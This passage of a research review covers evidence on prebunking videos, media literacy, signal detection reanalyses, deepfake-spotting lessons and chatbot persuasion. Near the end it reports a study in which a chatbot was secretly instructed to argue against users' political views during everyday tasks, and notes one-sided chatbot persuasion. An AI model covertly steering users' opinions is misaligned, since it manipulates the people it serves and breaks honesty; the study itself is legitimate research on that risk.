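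The first number probably counts many people more than once. An appendix lists how many people each video reached in each country, and these figures add up to about 124 million. In France, each of the three videos reached between 10.3 and 10.4 million people, and the pattern is similar in Germany, Italy and Poland. Moonshot also reports that the adverts reached YouTube's entire audience aged 45 and over in the countries where they ran, so the three videos probably reached mostly the same people. If everyone reached saw all three, the campaign reached about 41 million people.

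YouTube estimated the improvement by asking a sample of viewers one question within 48 hours and comparing their answers with those of people who had not seen the video. The surveys covered 304,565 people in four countries. Viewers were on average 1.53 percentage points more likely to pick the right technique. Moonshot multiplied each video's gain in a country by its reach there and added up the results. The 1.5 million is therefore an extrapolation from a multiple-choice question, and someone who saw three videos can be counted three times. The video on discrediting had no effect in Germany, and two of the three videos had no effect in Poland.

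Moonshot made a second estimate, of about 2 million, from a post-election survey experiment. Because people in paid surveys are more attentive than people waiting for a YouTube clip to start, it divided the survey results by six before multiplying them by reach. The divisor comes partly from the comparison of academic and government nudge trials that Chater and Loewenstein cite. This reduced the average survey gain to 1.61%, close to the 1.53% on YouTube, but the match depends on the divisor. If the divisor holds more generally, most of the effects reported in online experiments with these videos would shrink to close to zero in a real campaign.

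In *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) report the survey experiment, in which 19,735 people aged 45 and over watched either one of the videos or, for comparison, highlights of Lionel Messi's football career. The 50-second videos improved people's ability to name the technique by 0.20 to 0.38 SD. When people rated how manipulative items were, the videos improved their ability to tell manipulative items from harmless ones on the same topic by only 0.08 to 0.12 SD. The smaller effect matters more, because a voter looking at a forged bulletin has to notice that something is wrong without a list of techniques to choose from.

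The effects behind these averages varied widely. In Spain, the video about missing context improved people's recognition of that technique by 0.28 SD, but among Flemish-speaking Belgians it worsened recognition by 0.16 SD. Moonshot's estimate counts the Flemish result as zero. Education also mattered, as it had in Lahore, where people with weak digital skills gained least. The longer scapegoating video helped only people with a moderate or high level of education to name the technique. Moonshot estimates the gain from the scapegoating videos at 3.7% for highly educated viewers and 0.6% for those with little education.

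### From recognising to sharing

All three of the European videos improved what Biddlestone and colleagues call sharing decisions, the gap between people's willingness to share harmless items and their willingness to share manipulative ones. The gap widened because people became more willing to share the harmless items, while their willingness to share the manipulative ones barely changed. One of the longer videos reduced that willingness by 0.04 SD, and another increased it by 0.07 SD. The researchers suspect that the videos encouraged people to share more of everything. A better ratio of harmless to manipulative posts may be worth having, but it would not have slowed the spread of the Irish deepfake.

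Those answers also described only what people intended to do. According to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, few field studies of prebunking exist and none measured behaviour such as sharing. Two campaigns on X tried to fill that gap. For *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (2025), Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues listed 967,640 people who followed accounts that had posted misinformation, as judged by the platform's own fact-checking programme. They paid X to show these people either a 30-second version of the emotional-language video from the YouTube trial or a video about how children learn. They then used software to rate the emotions in users' posts, and scores from NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites, to measure how reliable their links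 were.

The video made no visible difference. In the first campaign, 0.47% of each group's posts with links led to an unreliable site. In the second, the two groups' posts differed little in anger, fear or sadness, and the few significant differences were the opposite of the intended effect.

This result is weak evidence that the video fails, because most of its intended audience never saw it. To protect privacy, X targeted the adverts at only about 30% of the accounts on the researchers' list and replaced the rest with similar users. Only about a quarter of users in the sample were then shown a video. At most 7.5% of the people whose posts the researchers analysed had seen it, and the researchers could not tell which ones.

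If the video cut links to unreliable sites by a tenth among the people who saw it, a rough calculation puts the fall in the whole group's share of such links at less than 0.004 percentage points, because only 7.5% of the group saw the video. That effect would be hard to detect, since the two groups in the first campaign already differed by slightly more than that.

The team could not repeat the test under better conditions because the money left in its advertising account disappeared. When the researchers compared posts over the whole period, a day and a few hours, they got contradictory results, many of them statistically significant. Other teams have reported behavioural gains over short windows that they did not always choose in advance, and some of those gains may also be noise.

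Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, avoided the delivery problem by building their own feed. In four experiments, each with about 950 people, participants scrolled through a simulated social network and could like or share posts as they normally would. Partway through, the feed stopped to play either the emotional-language video or an unrelated one, which participants had to finish before continuing. This test was more favourable than any real platform would offer, because everyone saw the video and then saw the posts immediately afterwards.

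In the first two experiments, the feed contained real Twitter posts, and the video had no meaningful effect on likes or shares. The third used invented posts from the earlier laboratory studies, some with emotional manipulation and others with techniques such as personal attacks or scapegoating. The video did not reduce sharing of the emotionally manipulative posts. Sharing of those posts fell, by 0.16 SD, only in the last experiment, where the feed contained no other kind of manipulation. That feed resembled the usual test in prebunking research, in which everything on the screen relates to the lesson.

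The experiments with real posts are weaker evidence against prebunking than they appear. Wang and colleagues counted continued engagement with emotional posts as a failure, but an emotional post can be honest, and someone who had understood the video might reasonably share it. The typical participant also shared no more than one post after the video, so there was little sharing to prevent. The third experiment is stronger evidence because its posts were manipulative by design. People who had just watched a lesson about emotional manipulation did not apply it when other kinds of manipulation competed for their attention. Psychologists call this a problem of transfer, and it affects most kinds of teaching.

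Roozenbeek and colleagues give further reasons to expect little change in sharing even if an X campaign reached everyone. A video can prevent a share only if the viewer is one of the few people who share misinformation and does so by mistake. Research suggests that most of them share it out of partisanship or habit. The viewer must also watch the video properly and see a false post before the lesson fades. In the Côte d'Ivoire trial, many people were also willing to share stories they knew were false.

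The researchers also argue that sharing may be the wrong outcome to measure. Most people share very little of what they see, so a video could make many of them harder to fool without changing what they post. This is a fair defence for harms such as a voter staying at home or a pensioner paying a scammer, where the victim may share nothing. But no campaign described here measured whether viewers believed fewer falsehoods in daily life, lost less money to fraud or were more likely to vote after seeing a false claim that the election was cancelled.

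### How long the effect lasts

A prebunk also has to keep working until people encounter the falsehood. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) followed 11,759 people for about a month across five experiments. Reading a text that warned about a misleading petition on climate science had an effect of 0.74 SD at first, 0.38 SD after eight days and 0.28 SD after 29 days. The game *Bad News* had an initial effect of 0.78 SD, but after nine days it was no longer clear that there was any effect.

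Estimates differ on how long the effect of the emotional-language video lasts. Maertens and colleagues conclude that videos can remain effective for a month. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer*, a summary of their work, adds that a 30-second version worked as well as one of nearly two minutes, and that the effect of every format declined fastest in the first days. However, the study of the X campaigns cites an earlier experiment in which the same video's effect had decayed within 48 hours. Participants in all these experiments had agreed to take part, so people who half-watch an advert will probably forget it sooner.

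How much of the lesson people remembered was the best predictor of how long it protected them, ahead of how motivated they felt to resist manipulation. Reading the climate text again after about a week improved people's memory of it. At 29 days, the effect was 0.48 SD for these readers and 0.28 SD for those who had read it once, though the difference could have been due to chance. Playing the game a second time did not clearly restore its effect.

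Repeated campaigns suit elections better than fraud, since a cloned voice asking for money can come at any time of year. The European surveys also suggest that few people remember the campaigns. Three months after the elections, only about 3% of people shown a prebunk in the surveys recalled having seen it or a similar one before, although seven of the 12 countries had no paid adverts during the elections. Those who did recall the campaign were more confident that they could detect manipulation but generally worse at it.

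### People who think others need it more

Many people think prebunking would help others more than it would help them. In *Inoculation hesitancy*, Johnson and Madsen (2024) asked 151 Americans to rate how they and the average person deal with misinformation. Participants were more worried about misinformation than they thought others were, but they believed that they encountered less of it, detected it better and would benefit less from training videos. They said they were moderately likely to watch such videos. In a second study, people were less willing to watch videos from sources they distrusted or from partisan sources on the opposing side. The first sample was small and leaned liberal, so it provides little evidence of how conservatives would respond.

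An advert partly avoids this reluctance, because it appears whether or not people think they need it. On YouTube, advertisers can also run 20-second versions that viewers cannot skip. But people can still look away, and the Instagram figures suggest that most do. Distrust may matter more. Voters who distrust large technology companies are unlikely to welcome a lesson from Google about manipulation, and if they also distrust mainstream news, they may be among the people a forged bulletin could most easily mislead.

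Social media adverts can also supply facts instead of lessons. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* (Wertz, Babińska et al., 2026) reports 48 field tests in which Instagram adverts showed people who don't follow the news verified information on subjects such as vaccines and elections. The adverts made people's beliefs more accurate. Like the plain facts about election security that helped American Republicans, they are most useful against falsehoods that someone has foreseen.

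### Google's part in the evidence

Google, which has an interest in defences that target the audience, is involved in nearly every stage of this research. Google's Jigsaw unit funded the Instagram study. It also supported *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* and, with Moonshot, made and distributed the videos, according to the paper's acknowledgements. Jigsaw staff co-wrote the papers on the YouTube trial and on decay, and a Google researcher is an author of the X study. On YouTube, Google sells the advertising space and runs the surveys that measure the result.

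Unfavourable results have appeared despite this. The X study reported no effect, Biddlestone and colleagues described several ways the videos backfired, and the YouTube trial disclosed that it had missed its own threshold. However, the experiments that cast the most doubt on prebunking came from Wang and colleagues, who all work at universities.

The clearer problem is the choice of measure. YouTube's surveys are designed for advertisers who want to know whether people remember a brand, and they allow one short question. They can measure whether viewers recall a term from a video, but not whether those viewers go on to choose better sources. Roozenbeek and colleagues explain that they could not study behaviour on YouTube because the platform does not publish data such as viewing times. Google could compare what people watch in the weeks after a prebunk with what similar people watch without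 one. Until it publishes such a comparison or lets outsiders make one, nobody outside the company will know whether the largest campaigns, which reached tens of millions of people, changed viewers' behaviour.

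## Better judgement or more distrust

In YouTube's survey, a viewer who had started to doubt everything could have scored as well as one who had learned something. Developers who want to rely on trained audiences need to know which kind of viewer a lesson produces. Unlike a filter that blocks forged bulletins, a lesson might make people doubt real ones. Since 2023 psychologists have disagreed about whether prebunking improves people's judgement or just makes them more suspicious, partly because they measure judgement in different ways.

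### Separating skill from suspicion

Most researchers who test these interventions now use signal detection theory, which grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War. An operator had to decide whether a blip was a plane or static. He could catch more planes by reading the screen better, or by reporting more blips and accepting more false alarms. Judging news is similar. False items tend to seem more false than true ones, but the two kinds overlap, and each person has a cut-off above which they call an item false.

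Two numbers describe how a person judges. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), measures how well they separate false items from true ones, wherever they put the cut-off. Response bias, written c, measures the cut-off itself. When c is above zero, people wrongly reject true items more often than they wrongly accept false ones. Both numbers come from the same two percentages:

d′ = z(false items called false) − z(true items called false)

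c = ½ × [z(false items called false) + z(true items called false)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. It turns 30% into −0.52, 40% into −0.25, 50% into 0, 60% into 0.25 and 70% into 0.52.

Suppose that before a course people call 60% of false items and 30% of true items false, and that afterwards they call 70% of false items false. Whether they have become better at telling the two apart depends on how many true items they now call false.

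| | False items called false | True items called false | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| Afterwards, if people are only warier | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Afterwards, if people judge better | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0.00 |

A study that tested only false items would find the same ten-point gain in both cases. Bias (c) also rises a little in the last row, because people who catch more falsehoods call more items false overall. A rise in c is therefore worrying mainly when d′ does not rise too.

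Most trials measure discernment by subtracting one percentage from the other, which gives the right answer here but not always. If the people in the first row became so wary that they called 90% of false items false, and their d′ stayed the same, they would also call 69% of true items false. The gap would shrink from 30 points to 21 although their judgement had not changed.

When participants rate items on a scale, researchers can treat each point as a cut-off and plot the share of true items accepted against the share of false items accepted at each one, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. More distrust moves people along the same curve, while better judgement moves the curve further from the line that guessing would produce.

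In the Indian trial of Facebook's tips, online participants became less likely to believe true headlines as well as false ones. By a rough calculation from their average ratings, the tips improved their judgement slightly (d′ rose by 0.05) but mostly made them warier (c rose by 0.10).

### Three reanalyses of the same research

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) started the dispute by reanalysing five published studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. The original studies had mostly compared average ratings before and after play, often against a control group. The reanalysis used ROC curves, which measure discrimination (how well people tell true and false news apart) separately from a general tendency to call news false. When the true and false items were comparable, neither game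 improved discrimination. Players rated both true and false news as more false. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham were also two of the three researchers who later retested *Bad News* on Indian headlines.

In one of the five studies, players also rated three true tweets, which the original researchers left out of their report. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* describes four new replications that used more true tweets. Players believed false tweets less after the game, but their belief in true tweets fell by the same or almost the same amount. The replication teams caution that players may have started using the rating scale differently without believing the tweets any less.

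Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) defended inoculation in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, which reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Games and videos both improved participants' ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news, and neither increased response bias. The group includes Sander van der Linden, who helped develop the YouTube and Instagram videos, and Stephan Lewandowsky, another prominent inoculation researcher.

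In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford praises the paper for its open data and code and says it moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works. His reservation is that all 33 experiments came from the researchers' own extended group. If the experiments share a flaw, such as false items with unrealistically clear signs of falsehood, adding more of them does not remove it. Wang and colleagues' experiments make this a real possibility, since their video reduced sharing only when the feed's sole manipulation was the kind the video had just explained.

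The Southampton reanalysis covered two games and no videos, so it cannot contradict a finding about videos. The findings on games do conflict. The larger pool could detect a gain too small for five studies to show, but the four replications, which used more true tweets than the original study, also found little or no gain.

A third analysis, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, pools individual answers from 30 experiments by several research groups, with 30,530 people in total. It is a 2025 preprint that does not appear to have been published in a journal. Its researchers concluded that neither media literacy training nor inoculation improved discrimination, and that both made people more likely to call items false. They searched four databases for experiments in 2024, before Amar and colleagues published the Bihar results.

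The supplement to *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions* supports a weaker conclusion. Of the 19,260 people in the main comparison, 5,015 had received media literacy training and only 729 had received inoculation.

Media literacy raised d′ by an estimated 0.078, with a plausible range from −0.002 to 0.161, so a small gain is more likely than none. Bias rose by 0.106. For the people in the table's first row, these changes would mean catching about 65% of false items instead of 60% and wrongly rejecting about 32% of true ones instead of 30%, which most trainers would accept.

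The preprint estimated a gain of 0.002 for inoculation, with a range from −0.127 to 0.144. Because that range includes both a modest benefit and a modest loss, the preprint does little to refute Simchon and colleagues. However, bias rose by 0.104, which conflicts with their result.

The preprint's method also discards information. It reduces every rating scale to two categories and excludes participants whose answers fell at the midpoint of a scale with an odd number of points, with an overall loss of 28%. ROC analysis would have kept the finer ratings.

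In the preprint, media literacy training improved d′ by about 0.08 more among people with a higher degree than among those who had stopped at high school. The confidence interval for that difference only just excluded zero, and it included zero in a check on a smaller set of studies, but the difference matches the pattern in Lahore and in Moonshot's European surveys. Financial incentives raised d′ by 0.20, more than any lesson, without making people warier. People who judge better when money is at stake must already have some of the skill, which supports the view that many lack a reason to use it.

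The preprint's abstract also reports that discrimination improved three to four weeks after the intervention, but the supplement shows that the control groups improved too, and that people with media literacy training gained less than the controls at three weeks. Something other than the training, such as easier items in the later test, probably raised everyone's scores while the lesson faded, so the improvement isn't good evidence that lessons take time to work.

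*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* checked whether inoculation made people more dismissive in general. An inoculation that stressed accuracy made people 0.11 SD better at judging false statements that argued for delaying climate action. It did not meaningfully change how well they judged true statements on either side, so the small benefit did not come from blanket doubt.

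Pfänder and Altay have registered a plan to use signal detection theory to reanalyse experiments on many kinds of intervention against misinformation. When they presented *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* in June 2025, they had processed 13 experiments and said it was not yet clear whether such interventions help people tell true information from false or just make them more sceptical.

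### Why some pooled effects look so large

Other meta-analyses report far bigger benefits. *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* combines 49 experiments with 81,155 participants and finds an overall effect of 0.60 SD, almost twice the 0.32 SD that students in Bihar gained from a four-month course. The 0.60 figure is Cohen's d, which compares the average scores of two groups and is not the same as d′.

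The overall figure averages different outcomes. Media literacy training reduced belief in misinformation by 0.27 SD, improved discernment by 0.76 SD and reduced sharing by 1.04 SD. An effect of 1.04 SD would move an average person to the 85th percentile. It is hard to see why training with such a small effect on belief would have such a large effect on sharing, unless participants who have just been told not to spread falsehoods are telling the researchers what they want to hear. The trials that used real posts or simulated feeds found little or no change in sharing.

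Effects were larger among college students than among adults recruited through online work platforms, and larger when the training had several sessions, so a student in a multi-session course is an unusually good candidate for training. The average effect also depends on which trials researchers chose to publish, and nothing suggests that media literacy research has avoided the selective publication that inflated the reported effects of nudges.

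Studies of inoculation also find different results for belief and sharing. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* pooled 42 studies. Inoculation lowered the perceived credibility of false items by 0.36 SD and raised that of real ones by 0.20 SD, whereas general distrust would have lowered both. However, it had no significant effect on people's willingness to share misinformation.

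### What extra doubt costs

*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) looked directly for side effects. The researchers showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong two posts on a mock Facebook page. The posts contained fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, in either a standard version or one redesigned to cause less distrust. Participants then rated three true and two invented claims on a four-point scale.

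In the United States, standard tips for spotting false news lowered the rating of false claims by 0.14 points, and fact-checks lowered it by about 0.35. Most treatments also lowered the rating of true claims, by 0.10 to 0.16 points in the United States and Poland. No effect in Hong Kong was statistically significant.

Hoes and colleagues write in their summary that every intervention reduced belief in true claims, which goes further than their detailed results. The standard media literacy tips did not significantly reduce this belief in any of the three countries. The redesigned tips, which taught people to look for political bias, significantly reduced it in the United States and Poland, although the researchers had expected them to cause less scepticism. Neither version improved discernment.

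People did not generally lose trust in journalists, scientists or government either. A week later, all the effects had disappeared in the United States, the only country with a follow-up. The study did not test inoculation, though Stafford counts it as independent evidence that inoculation raises suspicion. In an *Author Correction*, the researchers disclosed funding from Meta, which runs literacy campaigns.

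Even a small loss of belief in true news may matter, because most people see far more true news than misinformation. Suppose the people in the table read 1,000 items, 50 of them false. If they only become warier, they believe five fewer falsehoods but reject 95 more true stories, or 19 for each falsehood avoided. If half the items were false, they would reject one more true story for each falsehood avoided. More suspicion therefore makes more sense when a feed contains many forgeries.

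A count of mistakes also has to allow for how much each one matters. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that rejecting the evidence for Covid vaccines does more harm than believing that 5G towers cause the disease. By the same reasoning, believing a false report that an election has been cancelled could harm a voter more than doubting 19 true, routine stories.

People may also be too suspicious already. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay combined 67 papers in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated news items. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of 303 comparisons, and the average difference was large, at 1.12 SD. Their errors leaned towards doubt, by 0.32 SD, whereas the invented people in the table start out slightly credulous. Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more to gain from helping people accept true news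 than from making them reject more false news.

Participants also separated true from false equally well whether or not a story suited their politics, but they were much more sceptical of stories that did not, by 0.78 SD. Partisans in these studies seem to have had more trouble accepting true stories that went against their politics than rejecting false ones that suited them. General warnings about fake news could give them another excuse to reject those true stories.

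These findings come mostly from places where doubt is already common. Europeans made up 54% of participants and Americans 34%, with only 6% from Asia and 2% from Africa. In Uttar Pradesh, where villagers believed most of the false headlines they heard, more suspicion might have been an improvement. The false items were also stories that fact-checkers had already identified, and people who are asked to rate accuracy are on their guard. When a clip of a cloned newsreader appears in a family WhatsApp group, fact-checkers have not yet identified it and nobody is asking the family to rate its accuracy.

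### The liar's dividend

General distrust does the most damage when it helps people dismiss real evidence as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Forgers have to make something convincing, but a politician caught on tape only has to call the recording fake, and can point to other people's forgeries or even to public warnings about deepfakes.

If a genuine recording of a politician involved in bribery leaked, 30% of the people in the table would dismiss it before taking the course. After the course, the figure would still be 30% if their judgement had improved, but 40% if they had only become warier, even before the politician denied anything. The politician's supporters would be the easiest to persuade that it was fake, because people more readily doubt news that does not suit them. Such denials do not always work, and most of the Sudanese commenters who heard Mubarak Ardol's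 excuse did not accept it, but widespread doubt makes the next denial more likely to succeed.

Distrust also weakens the other downstream defences. When the false bulletin about Catherine Connolly spread, voters needed to believe RTÉ and the Electoral Commission when they said polling would go ahead. Someone who had learned to doubt every bulletin might have rejected the fake but also ignored the correction. Fact-checks, emergency broadcasts and court evidence also depend on people believing true information.

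Suspicion does less harm when people can easily check what they doubt. If a voice that sounds like a daughter's asks for money, a parent can hang up and call her usual number. This takes a minute if the call was genuine and could protect their savings if it was fake. A lesson about this kind of fraud can therefore succeed by making people warier of all such calls, even if they never learn to tell real voices from fake ones. Most people cannot check a leaked recording of a minister so easily, so a lesson about political deepfakes has to teach better judgement or tell them whom to ask.

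None of the trials described here directly tested whether, after a lesson, people would still believe a genuine recording if the speaker in it called it fake. Researchers measured whether people still believed ordinary true headlines and claims afterward.

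## Training people to recognise AI-generated content

Most of the lessons described so far taught people to judge claims, and researchers tested them with headlines, posts or statements read aloud. Generative AI can also produce fake evidence for a claim, such as a newsreader's face or footage of an explosion. Lessons can teach people to look for flaws that show software made a clip, or to ignore how the clip looks and check where it came from. The deepfake trials discussed here mainly tested lessons about flaws, which work only as long as generated clips contain those flaws.

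### How well people spot current fakes

*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 973 American adults in November 2025 on 18 silent clips of everyday scenes. Half were real, and half came from OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants classified 62.5% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They made about as many mistakes on real clips as on generated ones, although they knew they were looking for fakes.

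Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, found a similar average, 60%, among 87 people who judged clips from Veo 3, LTX Video and Wan VACE. Participants recognised 79% of the clips animated from a still image, but only 43% of those made from a written prompt alone.

Crisis footage is a harder test and closer to the harm that worries governments. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, gave nine video generators the opening frame of real footage of wars, disasters and other emergencies and had them generate the rest of the clip. Twenty reviewers recognised the generated clips 60% of the time, falling to 45% for clips from Kling and 41% for those from Seedance 2.0. They also mistook real clips for generated ones 23% of the time. For 633 generated clips, all five reviewers who saw the clip thought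 it was real.

Reviewers caught 69% of the clips from open-source generators but 53% of those from closed ones, which run on a company's own servers. The most convincing fakes in this test therefore came from tools whose developers can still refuse requests. The test covered nine generators at one point in time, so this gap may not last.

Viewers cannot rely on software to recognise AI-generated clips for them. Liang and colleagues compressed and shrank generated clips, lowered their frame rate and added a fake news badge to imitate what happens to clips as they spread online. The share caught by specially trained AI detectors fell from 46% to 1.4%. Adding the badge to compressed clips cut the share from 30% to 14%, which suggests that detectors are unreliable at catching forged news bulletins.

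### Teaching people to look for flaws

*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons in an online experiment with 1,200 Americans. One group read tips describing five kinds of error, such as merged fingers, skin that looks too perfect and physically impossible shadows. A second group read the same tips with a fake image showing each error. A third looked for the errors in a timed game, a fourth practised on ten images and learned after each whether they were right, and a fifth read how image generators work.

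Everyone then judged ten fake and five real images. The fakes included images made with Midjourney and DALL-E 3, which OpenAI released in 2023, and images that had already gone viral.

| Lesson | Fakes spotted | Real images accepted | Fakes spotted two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 84% | 64% |
| Written tips | 69% | 83% | 68% |
| Illustrated tips | 74% | 80% | 68% |
| Game | 66% | 81% | 62% |
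| Practice with feedback | 60% | 84% | 64% |
| How generators work | 64% | 84% | 64% |

Only the two sets of tips produced statistically significant gains, and no lesson had a significant effect after two weeks. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 600 people. Those given the illustrated tips again did best, spotting 81% of fakes, compared with 69% for those given no lesson. This time the advantage was still significant two weeks later, at 78% against 69%.

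Geissler and colleagues conclude that the lessons did not make people more sceptical of real images, but their tests of this were inconclusive. In the first experiment, they could not rule out that the illustrated tips had lowered accuracy on real images by up to nine percentage points. By a rough calculation from the averages in the table, those tips made people slightly better at telling real images from fake ones (d′ rose by 0.21) but also warier (c rose by 0.26). In the second experiment, people who saw the illustrated tips accepted as many real images as the untrained group, while people who played the game accepted only 75%, compared with 83% in the untrained group.

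Results for video are worse. Vogler, Rauchfleisch and De Seta (2025), in *The short-term impact of an on-site literacy intervention on discerning deepfake videos*, tested 1,361 people in Switzerland on ten-second clips, some of them high-quality deepfakes. People struggled to tell deepfakes from real videos by visual features, and a brief lesson had no direct effect on their ability to do so.

Holmes, Somoray and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting fakes*, had no more success with much older fakes, taken from a dataset published in 2020. They gave some of their 391 participants, mostly in Australia and Singapore, a list of written tips from the MIT Media Lab. Average accuracy was 61%, with no difference between the groups. Those who read the tips did pay more attention to skin texture and facial movement, while the others relied more on gut feeling.

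Holmes and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found little support for simple tips. Feedback helped people judge still images in some experiments, but not in others that used better fakes. One-to-one sessions in which a teacher walked people through examples improved their accuracy on video, but cost much more than a poster. They also cite a study in which neither cash rewards nor warnings about the dangers of deepfakes made people more accurate. Since payment did help people judge news headlines, deepfake viewers seem to lack skill more than motivation.

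More practice may help a little. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues told 110 people which of their judgements had been wrong and then showed them the same videos again. On one of the two sets of videos, accuracy rose from 63% to 68%. Some of that gain could come from remembering the videos, and people still misjudged almost a third of them even after the feedback.

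None of these training experiments took place where literacy is low. In Geissler and colleagues' first experiment, 86% of participants had at least some college education. The Bihar course did reach families with little schooling, but its tests used spoken claims rather than images or video.

### Why these lessons age

Lessons that teach people to spot AI-generated content by its flaws can only cover the mistakes generators make when the lessons are written. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, catalogued the flaws in 100 face images from each of five generators: StyleGAN2 (2020), StyleGAN3 (2021), GRAM-HD (2023), Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) and the image tool in GPT-5 (2025). Among the images of people wearing glasses, the two sides of the glasses did not match in more than half of those from the three oldest generators, but matched in all of those from the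 two newest. A 2023 lesson that told people to check the glasses would not have helped them spot faces from the 2024 and 2025 generators.

Newer images were sometimes easier to recognise, however. Before any training, people who saw one image at a time answered correctly about 57% of the time with StyleGAN2 and nearly 80% of the time with GPT-5. The GPT-5 portraits looked too polished, which makes them easy to spot for now, but a forger can ask for a less polished image and a developer can change the default style. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites a study of landscapes, buildings and interiors in which people did substantially worse on images from more advanced models.

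Guo and colleagues also tested whether a lesson has to match the generator. They randomly assigned 524 people to a general lesson covering all five generators or a shorter one on the generator whose images they would be tested on. On single GPT-5 images, the general lesson raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points and the matching one by about 12. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, the general lesson lowered accuracy by about 7 points because people began to reject real photographs.

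When 342 of the participants took the test again five months later, their accuracy had not fallen significantly. The gains in Geissler and colleagues' first experiment did not last nearly as long. However, the main follow-up reused the images from the earlier test, and a third of the participants had dropped out.

A lesson matched to a particular generator also assumes that viewers know which tool made a clip, but clips on Facebook do not come with that information. Viewers would need a separate lesson for each popular generator and new lessons whenever one was updated. Guo and colleagues themselves expect visual inspection to become insufficient as models improve. They want platforms to show people an authentic image alongside a suspicious one.

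Geissler and colleagues are more optimistic. They point out that many forgers use cheap, fast tools because their audience is not paying close attention, so flawed fakes will keep circulating. This is a fair argument for teaching the tips, which takes minutes, but a weak one for relying on them, because the most damaging fakes are likely to come from people who take more care.

Outdated lessons may also leave people too confident. In Xue and colleagues' experiment, the quarter of participants who did worst got 45% of the clips right but had expected 59%. People who rated their own AI literacy highly did better than others, but overestimated themselves by more. Overconfident participants were also more willing to share clips, particularly ones they believed to be real. These are correlations, but Guo and colleagues' matching lessons did raise confidence. If the flaws people learned to spot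 then disappear, they may stay confident in their judgement.

Lessons about source and context should last longer because they do not depend on how a clip looks. An Irish voter who checked RTÉ's website would have found no report that the election was cancelled, however realistic the fake newsreader was. The best evidence for this kind of lesson comes from the Bihar course, but it tested students on statements read aloud, with no convincing footage to support them. It is not known whether the students would also have doubted videos of the same events.

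In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (Chen and Goh, 2026), 195 adults aged 21 to 40 judged clips of public figures and reported which clues they had used. They recognised 79% of the real clips and 72% of the deepfakes. Those who combined what they saw and heard with what they knew about the speaker or event were more accurate on the real clips but not on the deepfakes. This evidence is weak because the groups that used only one or two kinds of clue were small. If the finding holds up, knowing the context may help people accept genuine recordings more than it helps them spot deepfakes.

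Checking the source also fails when there is nothing to check against. In the first hour after an explosion, newspapers may not have confirmed it yet, and a leaked private recording may never have a second source. In those cases, a lesson can at most teach people to wait.

### Chatbots that argue

Text offers even less to inspect. In one study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people mistook text from OpenAI's GPT-4o for a human's 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation. Knowing that they are talking to a chatbot doesn't fully protect people, because a chatbot told to give only one side can change their minds using only true statements.

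Several large experiments published in 2025 tested whether chatbots could change people's views on political issues or candidates. In most of them, researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbot. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that long conversations full of information changed political attitudes most, but doubted whether people would choose to have them outside a survey.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested that doubt in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and paid 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. At the end of the trial, some of the users whose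 chatbot had not argued against their views had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes to basic income by 0.034 SD, equivalent to about one percentage point in a ballot on the policy, a difference that could be due to chance. A single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD, or 21 points. There were few opportunities for covert persuasion. Five weeks in, only a third of users had seen an argument about basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. Even then, 40% never saw one.

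Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot cannot force people into a political debate. This is more reassuring about an assistant that drops hints than about a voter who asks a chatbot whom to vote for, since that voter chose to start the open conversation. The trial also covered only one policy, and the researchers measured the 21-point shift immediately after the conversation, so it may have faded.

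### Warnings about persuasion

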